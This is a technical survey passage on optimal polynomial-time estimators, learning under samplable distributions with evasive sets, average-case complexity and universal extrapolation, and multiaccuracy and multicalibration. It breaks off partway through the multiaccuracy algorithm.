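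Let S be any efficient function with values between −1 and 1, which may also use P's output. Its correlation with the error P − f is c = E[(P − f)S]. S can be seen as a strategy for betting that P is too high where S is positive and too low where S is negative. P is orthogonal if c is close to zero for every efficient S.

Suppose first that no efficient rival beats P by more than δ. The predictor P − tS is an efficient rival for any number t, and its error is

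E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2tc + t²E[S²] ≤ E[(P − f)²] − 2tc + t².

Choosing t = c makes the rival better than P by at least c². Therefore c² ≤ δ, so the correlation is at most √δ. This direction requires advice because the rival needs a rough value of c for each size k. Rounding c down to a power of two is accurate enough, so the advice can be very short.

For the other direction, suppose that every efficient function has a correlation of at most γ with the error of P. For any rival Q with outputs between 0 and 1,

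E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)].

The middle term on the right is never negative. The last term is twice the correlation of P's error with the efficient function Q − P, so it is at least −2γ. Q therefore beats P by at most 2γ.

Only the first direction involves a square root, and this loss is unavoidable. If we add one percentage point to every output of a perfectly calibrated predictor, its squared error rises by only 0.0001, but its error now has a correlation of 0.01 with the constant function S = 1. (Multiaccuracy, the subject of a later section, asks for orthogonality to a chosen class of functions instead of all efficient ones.)

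### Which rules of probability carry over

If the outputs of an optimal estimator deserve to be called probabilities, they should obey the usual rules, at least approximately.

**Calibration.** Suppose P outputs values between 0.7 and 0.8 on a fraction α of inputs, and these outputs are too high by b on average. A rival could subtract b from each of these outputs and lower the overall squared error by αb². If no rival beats P by more than δ, then b is at most √(δ/α). With δ = 0.0001, the outputs in a range that covers a quarter of the inputs are off by at most 2 percentage points on average. The bound is 10 points for a range that covers 1 percent of inputs. For a range that covers one input in 10,000, it is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

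If P₁ and P₂ are orthogonal estimators for f₁ and f₂, then P₁ + P₂ is an orthogonal estimator for f₁ + f₂. This holds because the error of the sum is the sum of the two errors, so its correlation with any S is the sum of their correlations with S.

**Conditional probabilities.** Let L be a set of inputs. Suppose one orthogonal estimator predicts whether x is in L, and another predicts the function that equals f on L and 0 elsewhere. Dividing the second output by the first, and limiting the result to the range of f, gives an optimal estimator for f on inputs drawn from L, but ε grows by a factor of one over the probability of L. In the hard-core example, let L be the inputs whose answer is "yes". Both estimators output 1/2, so their ratio is 1, which is the right answer for every input in L.

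**Products.** Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ come from independent distributions. The product P₁(x₁)P₂(x₂) should then estimate f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂), so that two unrelated hard-core bits are both 1 with probability 1/4. The error splits into two parts:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)f₂.

The first part is easy to handle because P₁ is efficient and P₂'s error has almost no correlation with efficient functions. The second part contains f₂, which may be infeasible to compute, so the theorem assumes that an efficient process can draw a question x₂ together with its answer f₂(x₂), as an examiner can when setting problems that the candidates can't solve. Someone betting against P₁ could then generate such pairs without help, so f₂ gives them no new advantage. The theorem also assumes that an efficient process can draw x₁.

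If no efficient rival beats P₁ or P₂ by more than δ in expected squared error, and δ is small, the two predictors must nearly agree on most inputs. Their average is also an efficient predictor, and its expected squared error is the mean of their two errors minus a quarter of E[(P₁ − P₂)²]. The average can't beat either one by more than δ, so E[(P₁ − P₂)²] is at most 4δ. With δ = 0.0001, the two predictors typically differ by no more than about 2 percentage points. In this sense, each question has one right probability for efficient reasoners, although the two predictors can still disagree strongly on rare inputs.

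Uniqueness can extend to conditional probabilities even where the condition is false. Suppose that it is hard to tell when an input lies outside a set M, so that the optimal estimator for membership of M never gets too close to 0. Then any two optimal estimators for a question conditional on M nearly agree across the whole distribution, including inputs outside M. Informally, one could ask how likely 7614829 would be to have some further property if it were prime. If the number is not prime, classical logic gives no reason to prefer one answer over another, because a false premise implies everything.

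### When a reduction preserves the best guess

An average-case reduction translates inputs of one problem into inputs of another, so one can solve the first problem by running a heuristic algorithm for the second on the translated inputs. The same method can fail for optimal estimators.

In an easy version of the hard-core problem, the predictor sees x and y themselves and can compute the answer exactly. Translating (x, y) to (g(x), y) preserves the answer and produces exactly the right distribution, but it destroys useful information. The optimal estimator for the translated problem always outputs 1/2, so applying it after the translation gives an error of 1/4 when an error of 0 is possible.

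A pseudo-invertible reduction rules this out with an extra condition. Given a translated input, an efficient algorithm must be able to sample the original inputs that could have produced it, with the right conditional probabilities. The one-way function violates this condition because no efficient algorithm can recover x from g(x). When this condition and the usual ones on answers and distributions hold, an optimal estimator for the translated problem gives one for the original problem. If a rival could beat the resulting estimator on the original problem, another rival could beat the optimal estimator on the translated problem by sampling an original input and answering that instead.

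Pseudo-invertible reductions still have complete problems. Every NP question whose inputs come from an efficient sampler reduces to one such problem. The complete problem's inputs contain two random strings, which may by chance begin with the program for the question and the program for the sampler. If these programs are 100 bits each, the density ratio between the translated distribution and the complete problem's distribution can reach 2^200. The ratio doesn't grow with k, but it would be too large for any realistic error term to offset.

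### An estimator for every problem

The first existence theorem treats the question's size k and the predictor's resources j as separate parameters. It holds for every function f, including uncomputable ones. For each k and j, the advice is the program of at most about log₂ j bits that has the lowest squared error under D_k when run for j steps. The estimator runs this program on the input.

A rival might use more than j steps, say j². But its program is among the candidates at some higher level polynomial in j, so the estimator at that level does at least as well as the rival. The estimator at level j can therefore do worse than the rival only if the estimator's error decreases from level j to that higher level.

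Error can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever. If the levels are 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, and the error starts at 0.25, at most 25 steps between levels can lower it by 0.01 or more. At least one of the first 26 steps must therefore lower it by less than 0.01. That step could be as late as the 26th, which starts at a number with about 10 million digits.

This slow growth appears in the theorem's error term. Let ε(k, j) be the amount by which a given rival beats the estimator at size k and level j. The theorem guarantees that

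Σ ε(k, j) / (j log j) ≤ M log log p(k),

where the sum runs over all j from 2 upwards, M is a constant and p is a polynomial. The weights 1/(j log j) add up to infinity, so ε can't stay above a fixed level for all large j. An ε of 1/log j is small enough, but 1/log log j is too large.

### Finding the estimator by searching through programs

The advice in this theorem may be impossible to find. The second existence theorem avoids that problem when an efficient sampler can produce random questions x together with answers t. The answers may be noisy, as long as they are unbiased, meaning that the average of t for each x is f(x). The estimator then works as follows:

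1. List every program of at most about log₂ j bits.
2. Draw a set of question-answer pairs from the sampler.
3. Run each program for j steps on each question, and record its mean squared difference from the answers.
4. Choose the program with the lowest score and run it on the input.

Noise in the answers doesn't change which program has the best expected score, because it adds the same amount to every program's score in expectation. If h(x) is a program's output, then E[(h(x) − t)²] = E[(h(x) − f(x))²] + E[(t − f(x))²], and the last term does not depend on h. With enough samples, all the measured scores are close to their expected values, so the winner's expected score is close to the best program's. This is the same reasoning as in agnostic learning, applied to the class of all short programs.

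The estimator needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses. If the sampler uses none, a single algorithm without advice is optimal even against rivals with a logarithmic amount of advice.

The search takes a lot of computation. With j equal to one million, it covers the roughly one million programs of up to 19 bits. The construction draws 722 samples when answers and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the search could take about 760 trillion steps. Even then, the proof allows each measured score to be off by 1/√19, or about 0.23. That is a large margin, because always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.25 on any yes-or-no question. An earlier version of the construction draws j² samples, which makes the scores much more accurate but the search far slower.

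Kosoy applied the earlier version to predicting the next bit of an unknown sequence. The sampler picks a random time limit, runs a random program for that long, and uses the first k bits of the program's output as the question and the next bit as the answer. This setup resembles prediction with the universal distribution, but with a time limit. Kosoy claimed that the resulting predictor is optimal for every sequence that a randomised machine produces in slightly more than polynomial time, but left the details of the proof unfinished.

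### Problems with no optimal estimator

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the answer depends only on k and is "yes" if the k-th computer program halts. One bit of advice for each k is enough to answer perfectly.

An estimator that is optimal against rivals without advice must also match rivals with one bit of advice. Such a rival switches between two ordinary algorithms, one that treats the bit as 0 and one that treats it as 1. The estimator is nearly as good as each, and therefore nearly as good as any way of switching between them. If ε must vanish as k grows, the estimator would then have to be right about halting for all large k, which no algorithm can be. The same argument works for computable answers that take too long to compute.

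These problems don't contradict the theorem about program search, because an efficient sampler could not supply the answers. They show that a best efficient predictor need not exist, since each algorithm in an endless series may improve on the last at some sizes.

### What the slow error terms leave

The existence theorems have little direct practical value. The sum above allows ε to stay large at every level j up to 2^((log k)^c), for any constant c. With k = 1,000 and c = 2, that bound is about 10^30, so an estimator could be useless at every level below 10^30 and still satisfy the definition. For the same reason, the definition treats any question that an algorithm can answer in time 2^((log k)^c) as completely certain, although the algorithm may be far too slow to use.

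The rules for calibration, uniqueness and conditioning are more useful because they don't depend on these theorems. They give explicit bounds for any gap δ between a predictor and its best rival. Nobody can measure δ directly, since that would mean ruling out every efficient algorithm. But one can search for a function that correlates with the predictor's errors, and any function found this way immediately gives a better predictor.

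### One distribution or a family

The definition above uses a family of distributions, one for each size. Kosoy had earlier developed a version with a single distribution μ over strings of all lengths, under the names "optimal predictors" and "optimal predictor schemes". In this version, only the resource level j grows, so the predictor gets more and more time for a fixed mixture of questions. The results on calibration, sums, products, conditioning, uniqueness and reductions all have counterparts in this version, as does the program search.

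The existence theorems for μ guarantee only that ε(j) goes to zero faster than some power of 1/log log j. For example, the square root of 1/log log j, with base-2 logarithms, is still 0.35 when j is 10^80.

Using a single distribution also allows a trivial solution. Suppose μ gives strings of length n a total probability proportional to 1/n². A program of about log j bits can store the yes-or-no answers for all strings of up to about log log j bits. The remaining strings have a total probability of roughly 1/log log j, which is small enough to fall within the allowed error. A lookup table that answers 1/2 on all longer strings therefore qualifies as optimal for any yes-or-no question.

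The family version rules out this solution. If D_k is uniform over k-bit strings, a table of all the answers has 2^k entries, and a program can't contain it until j reaches about 2^(2^k), far beyond the range that the error term allows. The family version is therefore harder to satisfy, and an estimator that is optimal in this sense has to do well on long inputs.

### When the input distribution changes

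Suppose that no efficient rival beats P by more than δ under the training distribution, and that an efficient algorithm can recognise a group of inputs that makes up a fraction α of that distribution. A rival could use another efficient predictor Q inside the group and copy P everywhere else. If Q's error inside the group is lower by m, the rival's overall error is lower by αm, so m is at most δ/α. With δ = 0.0001, no efficient predictor can beat P by more than 0.01 on a group that makes up 1 percent of inputs. For a group that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, the bound is 1, so it gives no guarantee.

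The theory extends this to general changes of distribution through its own notion of dominance, which requires an efficient function W, with values between 0 and some bound B, such that the test probability of each input x is approximately W(x) times its training probability. For each threshold t, a rival could use Q where W(x) is at least t and copy P elsewhere, and would gain at most δ in training. Adding up the gains over all thresholds from 0 to B shows that Q beats P by at most Bδ in the test. In the earlier example of four groups, the largest ratio was 8, so if a program can recognise the groups, a gap of 0.0001 in training becomes at most 0.0008 in the test.

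This resembles the density-ratio bound, which works for any ratio below B. Here, an efficient algorithm must also be able to compute the ratio. The hard-core example shows why. Let the training distribution be the original one, and let the test distribution contain only inputs whose answer is "yes". These are about half of the original inputs, so the density ratio is about 2 on them and 0 elsewhere. The test inputs are also easy to generate by picking x and y at random and redrawing both until the answer is "yes".

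The constant 1/2 is optimal in training and has an error of 1/4 under both distributions, so the ordinary density-ratio bound holds. But in the test, the constant 1 has no error, so a change with a ratio of only about 2 is enough for a trivial rival to beat the constant 1/2 by 1/4. The rule for conditional probabilities gives the right answer, 1, but using it requires knowing which set the test inputs come from, and a predictor frozen after training does not have that information.

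## Learning when inputs come from an efficient sampler

A frozen predictor has no information about a change in its inputs, but a learner that receives labelled examples from the new distribution does. In the hard-core example, a few labelled test inputs would show that the answer there is always "yes". A definition of good learning must still specify which distributions the learner must handle.

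Valiant's definition requires the learner to succeed under every distribution, while much later work requires success under only one, usually a very simple one. In 1993, Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton considered an intermediate requirement called samplable PAC learning, in which the learner must succeed under every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample from, without being given a description of the distribution.

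### Three demands on a learner

Requiring learners to succeed on every input distribution has led to many more hardness results than algorithms. In *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025) trace this to the technique of building a hard problem, such as factoring, into the input distribution, which can make even a very simple concept class hard to learn.

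Fixing the distribution in advance makes learning much easier. Most work of this kind assumes a product distribution, in which the features of an input are independent. Under that assumption, there are fast learners for DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) and for intersections of linear classifiers, both of which have strong hardness results in the distribution-free setting. But features of real data are usually correlated. *Learning with distributional inverters* (Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2021) notes that nobody judges an image classifier by its accuracy on random pixels.

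The usual argument for assuming samplable inputs is that whatever produces them also has limited computing power. This argument also applies to learning. Blanc and colleagues add that if drawing one example takes more than polynomial time, then so does collecting data and learning from it, however fast the learner is.

The middle demand's weakness is that samplability is necessary for realism but far from sufficient. Efficient samplers can produce encrypted messages, or random strings labelled by a pseudorandom function, which look nothing like most data people want to learn from. The uniform distribution is also samplable, so the cryptographic argument that some efficient functions are unlearnable still applies. Blanc and colleagues therefore treat samplability as a baseline requirement for real distributions, and samplable PAC as a first refinement of Valiant's model.

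### Sets that small samplers mostly miss

Still, Blanc and colleagues construct a concept class that needs exponentially many examples in the distribution-free setting but only polynomially many under samplable distributions. They start from the proof that learning a class with large VC dimension requires many examples. That proof uses inputs spread evenly over a large shattered set, so it does not apply if no efficient sampler can spread its outputs over that set.

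They therefore look for a large set H of n-bit strings that every small sampler mostly misses. A sampler here is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns coin flips into an input, and its size s is the number of gates.

No non-empty set H satisfies the simplest definition, which would require every size-s sampler to give H a total probability below ε. A circuit with about n gates can output the same member of H every time, and a larger one can store about s/n members and choose among them at random.

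The definition that works ignores a limited number of such points. A distribution (ε, k)-misses H if removing some k points from H leaves a set with probability below ε. For example, suppose a distribution puts 90 percent of its probability on 1,000 members of H, half a percent on the other members, and the rest outside H. Its samples land in H 90.5 percent of the time, but it (1%, 1,000)-misses H because removing those 1,000 members leaves only half a percent. For given ε, k and s, the set H is evasive if every size-s sampler (ε, k)-misses it.

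Evasive sets exist because there are relatively few small circuits. We put each n-bit string into H independently with probability δ and consider any single distribution D.

1. Set aside the strings that have probability at least 1/k under D. There are at most k of them.
2. Each other string contributes at most 1/k to the probability of H. The expected total of these contributions is at most δ.
3. A sum of many small independent terms rarely rises far above its mean. If ε is at least 2δ, a Chernoff bound (a standard inequality for such sums) shows that the total reaches ε with probability at most e^(−εk/6).
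4. With N samplers to consider, the probability that H fails against at least one of them is at most N · e^(−εk/6). This is below 1 once k exceeds 6 ln(N)/ε, so some choice of H works against all N.

This proof uses only the number of samplers, N. If each sampler has a description of 10,000 bits, N is 2^10,000, and k is about 830,000 for ε = 5 percent. For circuits with s gates, where s is at least n, ln N is of order s log s, so k is of order (s log s)/ε.

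### Why memorising is enough

The concept class consists of every function that is 0 outside H. It shatters H, so its VC dimension is the number of strings in H.

Under small samplers, a very simple learner succeeds. It stores the labels of the examples it has seen and outputs 0 for everything else, without needing to know H. It can err only on members of H that were missing from its m examples. Apart from k points, these have a total probability below ε. A point with probability q is missing from the sample with probability (1 − q)^m, so it adds q(1 − q)^m to the expected error. This is at most 1/(em), where e is 2.718..., because likely points almost always appear in the sample and unlikely ones matter little. The expected error is therefore at most

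ε + k/(em).

For the 10,000-bit samplers above, about 6.1 million examples reduce the second term to 5 percent, so the expected error is at most 10 percent.

Now take n = 100 and δ = 2^(−50). Blanc and colleagues show that some evasive H contains at least 2^50 strings, or about 1.1 × 10^15, so the VC dimension is at least 2^50. By the earlier argument about shattered sets, 2^49 examples can still leave a learner with an average error of at least a quarter. Under samplers of size s, the number of examples grows only as (s log s)/ε². Leaving out the constant factor, this formula gives:

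| Sampler size s | Examples for ε = 10% | Examples for ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gates | 1.0 million | 100 million |
| 10,000 gates | 13 million | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 gates | 2.0 billion | 200 billion |

With ε at 10 percent, the formula does not reach 2^50 until the sampler has about 300 billion gates.

The class is artificial, and the learner finds no pattern in the labels. Its output is useless as a fixed predictor for other samplers, since a circuit with about 100 gates can always output a single string that the stored table gets wrong. Samplability makes it easier to learn afresh from each new source, but does little to ensure that a predictor trained on one source will work on another.

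### Functions that are easy to compute

Most functions in this class can only be computed by enormous circuits. Classes of polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension, so for them assuming an efficient sampler can only reduce running time. Any proof that it does so must rely on an unproven assumption, because if P = NP, every such class would be efficiently learnable under all distributions.

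Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist and rely on a new conjecture that explicit evasive sets exist. Such a set has more than polynomially many members and evades all polynomial-size samplers, although a small circuit can check whether a string belongs to it. If both assumptions hold, some class of polynomial-size circuits is learnable in polynomial time under samplable distributions but not under all distributions.

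The class consists of pseudorandom functions, altered to output 0 outside H. Under a samplable distribution, memorising works as before. Under the uniform distribution over H, an accurate learner could be used to break the functions' pseudorandomness. This attack needs many random members of H, which no efficient algorithm can produce, so the proof supplies them in advance as advice. The one-way functions must therefore also resist attackers who have advice.

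Nobody is likely to prove the conjecture soon, because it implies that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could sample almost uniformly from any set whose membership can be checked efficiently. The main evidence for the conjecture is that it holds relative to a random oracle, a random function that every algorithm may query. For n = 100, H can be the set of strings x for which the oracle's roughly 50 bits are all 1. Checking a string takes about 50 queries, but finding a new member by trial takes about 2^50 attempts, and no faster search exists because the oracle has no structure.

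One-way functions also exist relative to a random oracle, so the whole separation holds there. An earlier separation, implicit in Xiao's 2010 work, used a specially designed oracle relative to which one-way functions do not exist, so it is weak evidence about the real world, where they probably exist.

Even among efficient samplers, a moderate increase in size can greatly increase the number of examples needed. For each size t, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that is learnable with about (s log s)/ε² examples under every sampler of size s up to t, but needs exponentially many under one sampler with on the order of t · n · log t gates. With n = 100, t = 10,000 and ε = 10 percent, and again leaving out constants, this sampler is about 1,300 times larger than t and raises the requirement from 13 million examples to about 2^49.

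To do this, they generate H with a short recipe that makes any moderately large group of its members behave like independent random strings. This is random enough for the counting proof to work against small circuits, but a somewhat larger circuit can follow the recipe and output a uniformly random member. So anyone relying on a guarantee for samplable inputs needs some idea of how complex their source is. It is an open problem what should replace the VC dimension as the measure of how many examples samplable PAC learning needs.

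### Extending learners for simple distributions

Evasive sets show that samplability can help, but they do not give algorithms for natural concept classes. Two other lines of work extend learners designed for simple distributions.

Binnendyk and colleagues assume that a known sampler S turns uniform coin flips r into inputs x = S(r). Their method has three steps:

1. Define a new target function g(r) = f(S(r)), whose inputs are uniform.
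2. Run a learner for the uniform distribution on g. Whenever it asks for g(r), compute S(r) and request the label of that input. The result is a predictor h for g.
3. To predict f(x), choose a random r that satisfies S(r) = x, and output h(r).

The last step resembles the proof of the Impagliazzo–Levin theorem, with a learned predictor in place of an average-case algorithm. The inverter must again choose almost uniformly among all the strings r that produce x. If each x comes from 100 strings and h is wrong on exactly one of them, a uniform choice gives an error of 1 percent, but an inverter that always picks the bad string gives an error of 100 percent.

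The method requires a sampler that an efficient algorithm can invert, which excludes samplers that act as one-way functions. The concept class must contain the sampler and be closed under composition, so that g also belongs to it. The learner must also be able to request the label of any input it chooses, which is often impossible in practice.

Product distributions meet these conditions. For instance, a sampler can produce a bit that is 1 with probability 3/8 by reading three coin flips as a number from 0 to 7 and outputting 1 if the number is below 3. An inverter picks at random from 0, 1 and 2 when given a 1, and from the other five numbers when given a 0. In this way, Binnendyk and colleagues obtain a learner for AC⁰[p], the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits that can also count modulo a prime p, under all product distributions with concise descriptions. The learner runs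 in quasi-polynomial time, so the exponent grows like a power of log n.

They also show that all polynomial-size circuits would be learnable with queries under every samplable distribution if a strong enough "natural property" existed. A natural property is an efficient test that separates functions with small circuits from random functions. Such a test would also break every one-way function, so the assumption behind this more general result would rule out most cryptography.

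The distributional-lifting theorem of Blanc, Lange and colleagues gives a learner that uses only random labelled examples. It applies when a decision tree of small depth d splits the distribution into simple parts. For example, two yes-or-no questions might sort inputs into four groups, with independent features inside each group. If a base learner works on all the simple distributions in polynomial time, the new learner works on the mixture in time n^O(d), using 2^O(d) times a polynomial in n examples. The family of simple distributions must be closed under restrictions, meaning that fixing some features of a distribution in the family gives another distribution in the family.

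In a 2023 version of the theorem, by Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan, the learner first finds the tree and then trains a separate predictor in each part. This learner has to be able to request fresh inputs from any subset it chooses, however rare. The 2025 paper proves that random examples cannot supply enough information to find the tree.

Its own learner avoids that task by testing predictors directly. For each candidate tree, it divides the training examples among the leaves, runs the base learner on each part, and joins the results into one predictor. It then keeps the predictor that does best on a separate set of examples. The separate set is essential because most candidate trees are wrong, and with a wrong tree the base learner may fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. The correct tree is among the candidates and produces a good predictor, so the predictor that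 is kept must be nearly as good.

A careful search avoids trying all of the roughly n^(2^d) trees, but its running time still becomes impractical long before the amount of data it needs does. With n = 100 and d = 10, and ignoring the constants in the exponents, the n^d factor in the running time is 10^20, while the 2^d factor in the number of examples is only 1,024.

Some easily sampled distributions also need very deep trees. One example is the uniform distribution over 100-bit strings with an even number of 1s, which can be sampled by flipping 99 coins and setting the last bit to make the number of 1s even. After a tree has fixed 98 bits, the other two still depend on each other, so splitting this distribution into parts with independent bits takes depth 99. The inverter method avoids this problem because the first 99 bits of each string are the coin flips that produced it.

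### If NP were easy on average

Both methods rely on special structure in the distribution. If P equalled NP, which most researchers doubt, learning would be possible under all samplable distributions, because an efficient algorithm could find the smallest circuit that fits the training data, and a small circuit that fits enough data also predicts well. If NP problems were easy only on average, this search might be one of the rare cases where the algorithm fails. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that PAC learning combines average-case and worst-case requirements, since the learner needs to be accurate only on average over inputs but must succeed for every function in the class.

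For samplable distributions, average-case easiness is still enough for learning. If every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm that is errorless on average under every samplable distribution, then an efficient algorithm can agnostically learn polynomial-size circuits under every samplable distribution. Hirahara and Nanashima proved this in 2021 under the assumption that the algorithms for NP are deterministic, and Goldberg and co-authors extended it to randomised ones.

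*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* outlines the proof, which depends on how far one can compress the training data. An illustrative case has 5,000 examples and a circuit with a 1,000-bit description.

1. If the circuit produced the labels, they add at most about 1,000 bits to the shortest description of the inputs from which a program can quickly recover the data.
2. If coin flips produced the labels, they add about 5,000 bits.
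3. When NP is easy on average, an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of such descriptions well enough to distinguish the two cases.
4. A known conversion turns this test into an agnostic learner. The basic idea is to replace the true labels with coin flips one at a time. The test's output must change at some point, and there it gives some information about the true label.

The proof relies on samplability when it compares the first two steps. It bounds the two lengths under different time limits, so the comparison works only if extra time doesn't make the inputs themselves much more compressible. Typical outputs of an efficient sampler meet this condition because their computational depth is low. Inputs from other distributions may be deep, and the resulting uncertainty could exceed the 4,000-bit gap.

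The known ways of turning average-case algorithms for NP into worst-case ones are too weak to allow learning under all distributions by searching directly for a fitting circuit. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n/log n). The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions with several alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

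For a circuit of about 100 gates on 100-bit inputs, the training data might be 70,000 bits long. With 70,000 in place of n, and ignoring constants, the bound is more than 2^4,000 steps, while a table of all possible inputs has only 2^100 entries. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that a worst-case bound of 2^(n^0.499) for NP would be enough for a saving. It lists as an open problem whether average-case easiness allows any substantial saving over 2^n steps for linear-size circuits under arbitrary distributions.

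Deriving distribution-free learning from average-case easiness is also likely to be difficult, because no relativising proof can do it. Most standard proofs in this area relativise, meaning that they remain valid if every algorithm gains access to the same oracle. The impossibility follows from a 2022 result, cited by Blanc and colleagues, in which Hirahara and Nanashima construct an oracle relative to which the whole polynomial hierarchy is easy on average but distribution-free learning is still harder than samplable learning.

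*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* shows that the direct route faces a similar barrier. Deriving polynomial-time worst-case algorithms for the hierarchy from average-case ones is equivalent to tightening the time limit in estimates of description length. An estimate that lets the limit grow from t to a power of t would have to yield one that lets it grow only to t plus a polynomial in n. The paper proves that no relativising argument can achieve this improvement.

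### Universal extrapolation

Learning is still possible under a weaker assumption than average-case easiness, the absence of one-way functions, if the source of the data is typical. Blum and co-authors showed in 1993 that, under this assumption, every concept class is learnable on average under samplable distributions, where an efficient sampler also chooses the target function. Impagliazzo and Levin had suggested a more general method in 1990, which they called universal extrapolation, but gave no details. Hirahara and Nanashima supplied the details in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) and derived several kinds of learner from the method.

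The method uses a time-limited version of the universal distribution, Q^t. Q^t(x) is the probability that a universal computer has output x after running for t steps with t random bits as its program and data. Given the beginning of a sequence, the extrapolator draws the next bits with nearly the probabilities that Q^t assigns to them. It can do this by inverting the universal computer, which means picking, almost uniformly at random, input bits that would produce the observed beginning, and then reading off what comes next in the output. If one-way functions don't exist, this inversion is possible for most sequences from efficient sources.

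Suppose the data come from an unknown sampler with a d-bit program. Q^t, like the universal distribution, then dominates the true distribution with a factor of about 2^d. A factor this large made the earlier error guarantees useless, but in sequential prediction only its logarithm matters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probabilities, is at most about d bits for the whole sequence. This total is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual predictions, so with d = 1,000 and 100,000 predictions, the average is at most about 0.01 bits per prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, the predicted probability of any event is then off by at most about 6 percentage points on average.

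A learner with good probabilities can still choose labels poorly. If a label is 1 with probability 2/3, always guessing 1 is right two thirds of the time. A learner that outputs one extrapolated label guesses 1 only two thirds of the time, and is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Hirahara and Nanashima correct this by extrapolating the same label many times and taking the majority vote. In their first analysis, the number of examples grows as 1/ε⁵. A sharper analysis, based on the fact that the learner is minimising a loss, lowers this to 1/ε², a thousandfold reduction when ε is 10 percent.

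The paper shows that efficient agnostic learning is possible on average for data from unknown efficient samplers if and only if there are no one-way functions, including those secure only at infinitely many input lengths. Each sampler may contain s secret bits chosen by another unknown sampler, and the learner needs on the order of s/ε² examples, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Unlike the 1993 learner, this one allows the target function and the input distribution to depend on each other, because its output need not belong to the concept class.

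The learner's running time for a particular secret is polynomial in 2^d, where d is the secret's computational depth, while the number of examples does not depend on d. Efficient processes rarely produce deep strings. If a process runs in time t, its output has depth above c · log t + 20, for some constant c, with probability at most about one in a million. The learner is therefore fast for nearly all secrets that an efficient process produces, but it can be slow for a rare deep one.

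Removing this exception would require new ideas. A learner that was fast for every secret would break auxiliary-input one-way functions, which are weaker than ordinary one-way functions because they only have to resist each attacker for some values of a public parameter. Hirahara and Nanashima (2022) show that no relativising proof can rule these functions out merely by assuming that NP has efficient heuristics that sometimes give wrong answers. The 2021 learner for samplable distributions avoids this barrier because it assumes algorithms that output "don't know" when they fail.

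## Predictors that pass every test in a class

Learners for samplable distributions can handle a new source of inputs if they get labelled examples from it, but often nobody has such examples. A hospital that adopts another hospital's program for predicting five-year survival, for example, would have to wait five years to collect them. The program may still work there if it passed enough tests on its original data. An optimal polynomial-time estimator passes every efficient test, because its errors have almost no correlation with any efficient function, but nobody can run all those tests. It is more practical to choose a limited class of tests and have an algorithm search for any that the predictor fails.

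### A fault that calibration misses

In the four-group example, suppose now that the labels are partly random and a predictor estimates the probability of a positive label.

| Group | Training share | Test share | Positive labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| D | 5% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Average in training | | | 26% | 26% |
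| Average in test | | | 54% | 44% |

The predictor gives 60 percent for both group C, where 50 percent of labels are positive, and group D, where 90 percent are. In training, C is three times as common as D, so the combined rate of positive labels is (3 × 50 + 90)/4 = 60 percent, and the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the test, D is twice as common as C, and the combined rate rises to about 77 percent. The average prediction is then 10 points too low, although nothing has changed within any group.

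Predictions are 10 points too high in group C and 30 points too low in group D, and these errors cancel in the training mixture. Checking group D separately in the training data would have revealed the problem.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned such checks into a definition. Let C be a class of functions c(x) that give a weight to each input. In the simplest case, c is 1 inside some group and 0 outside it. A predictor p is multiaccurate for C, with tolerance α, if

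|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C,

where y is the outcome and E is the mean under the training distribution. This is the orthogonality condition for optimal estimators, restricted to the functions in C.

The groups can overlap, and there can be millions of them. For example, 100 yes-or-no attributes define about 3.9 million groups if each group consists of the people who have a particular four of those attributes.

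Multiaccuracy constrains only the average prediction in each group. If everyone in a group has a 50 percent chance of the outcome, a predictor that outputs 0 for half of them and 1 for the rest has the right average but is wrong for every member. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group. Among the members of a group who get prediction v, a fraction v must have the outcome, to within α. The definition exempts a fraction α of each group, since some predictions may occur too rarely to check.

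Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with discrimination. A lender's program might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability is the community's true average, the program is calibrated for that community, but the lender turns away members who would repay. Multicalibration prevents this if some group in C separates those members from the rest.

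### Find a violation, correct it, repeat

The algorithm for multiaccuracy has four steps:

1. Predict 1/2 for every input, or start from an existing predictor.
2. For each group in C, compare the average prediction with the average outcome.
3. If they differ by more than α in some group, add the difference to every prediction in that group. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
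4. Repeat until no group shows a difference above α.

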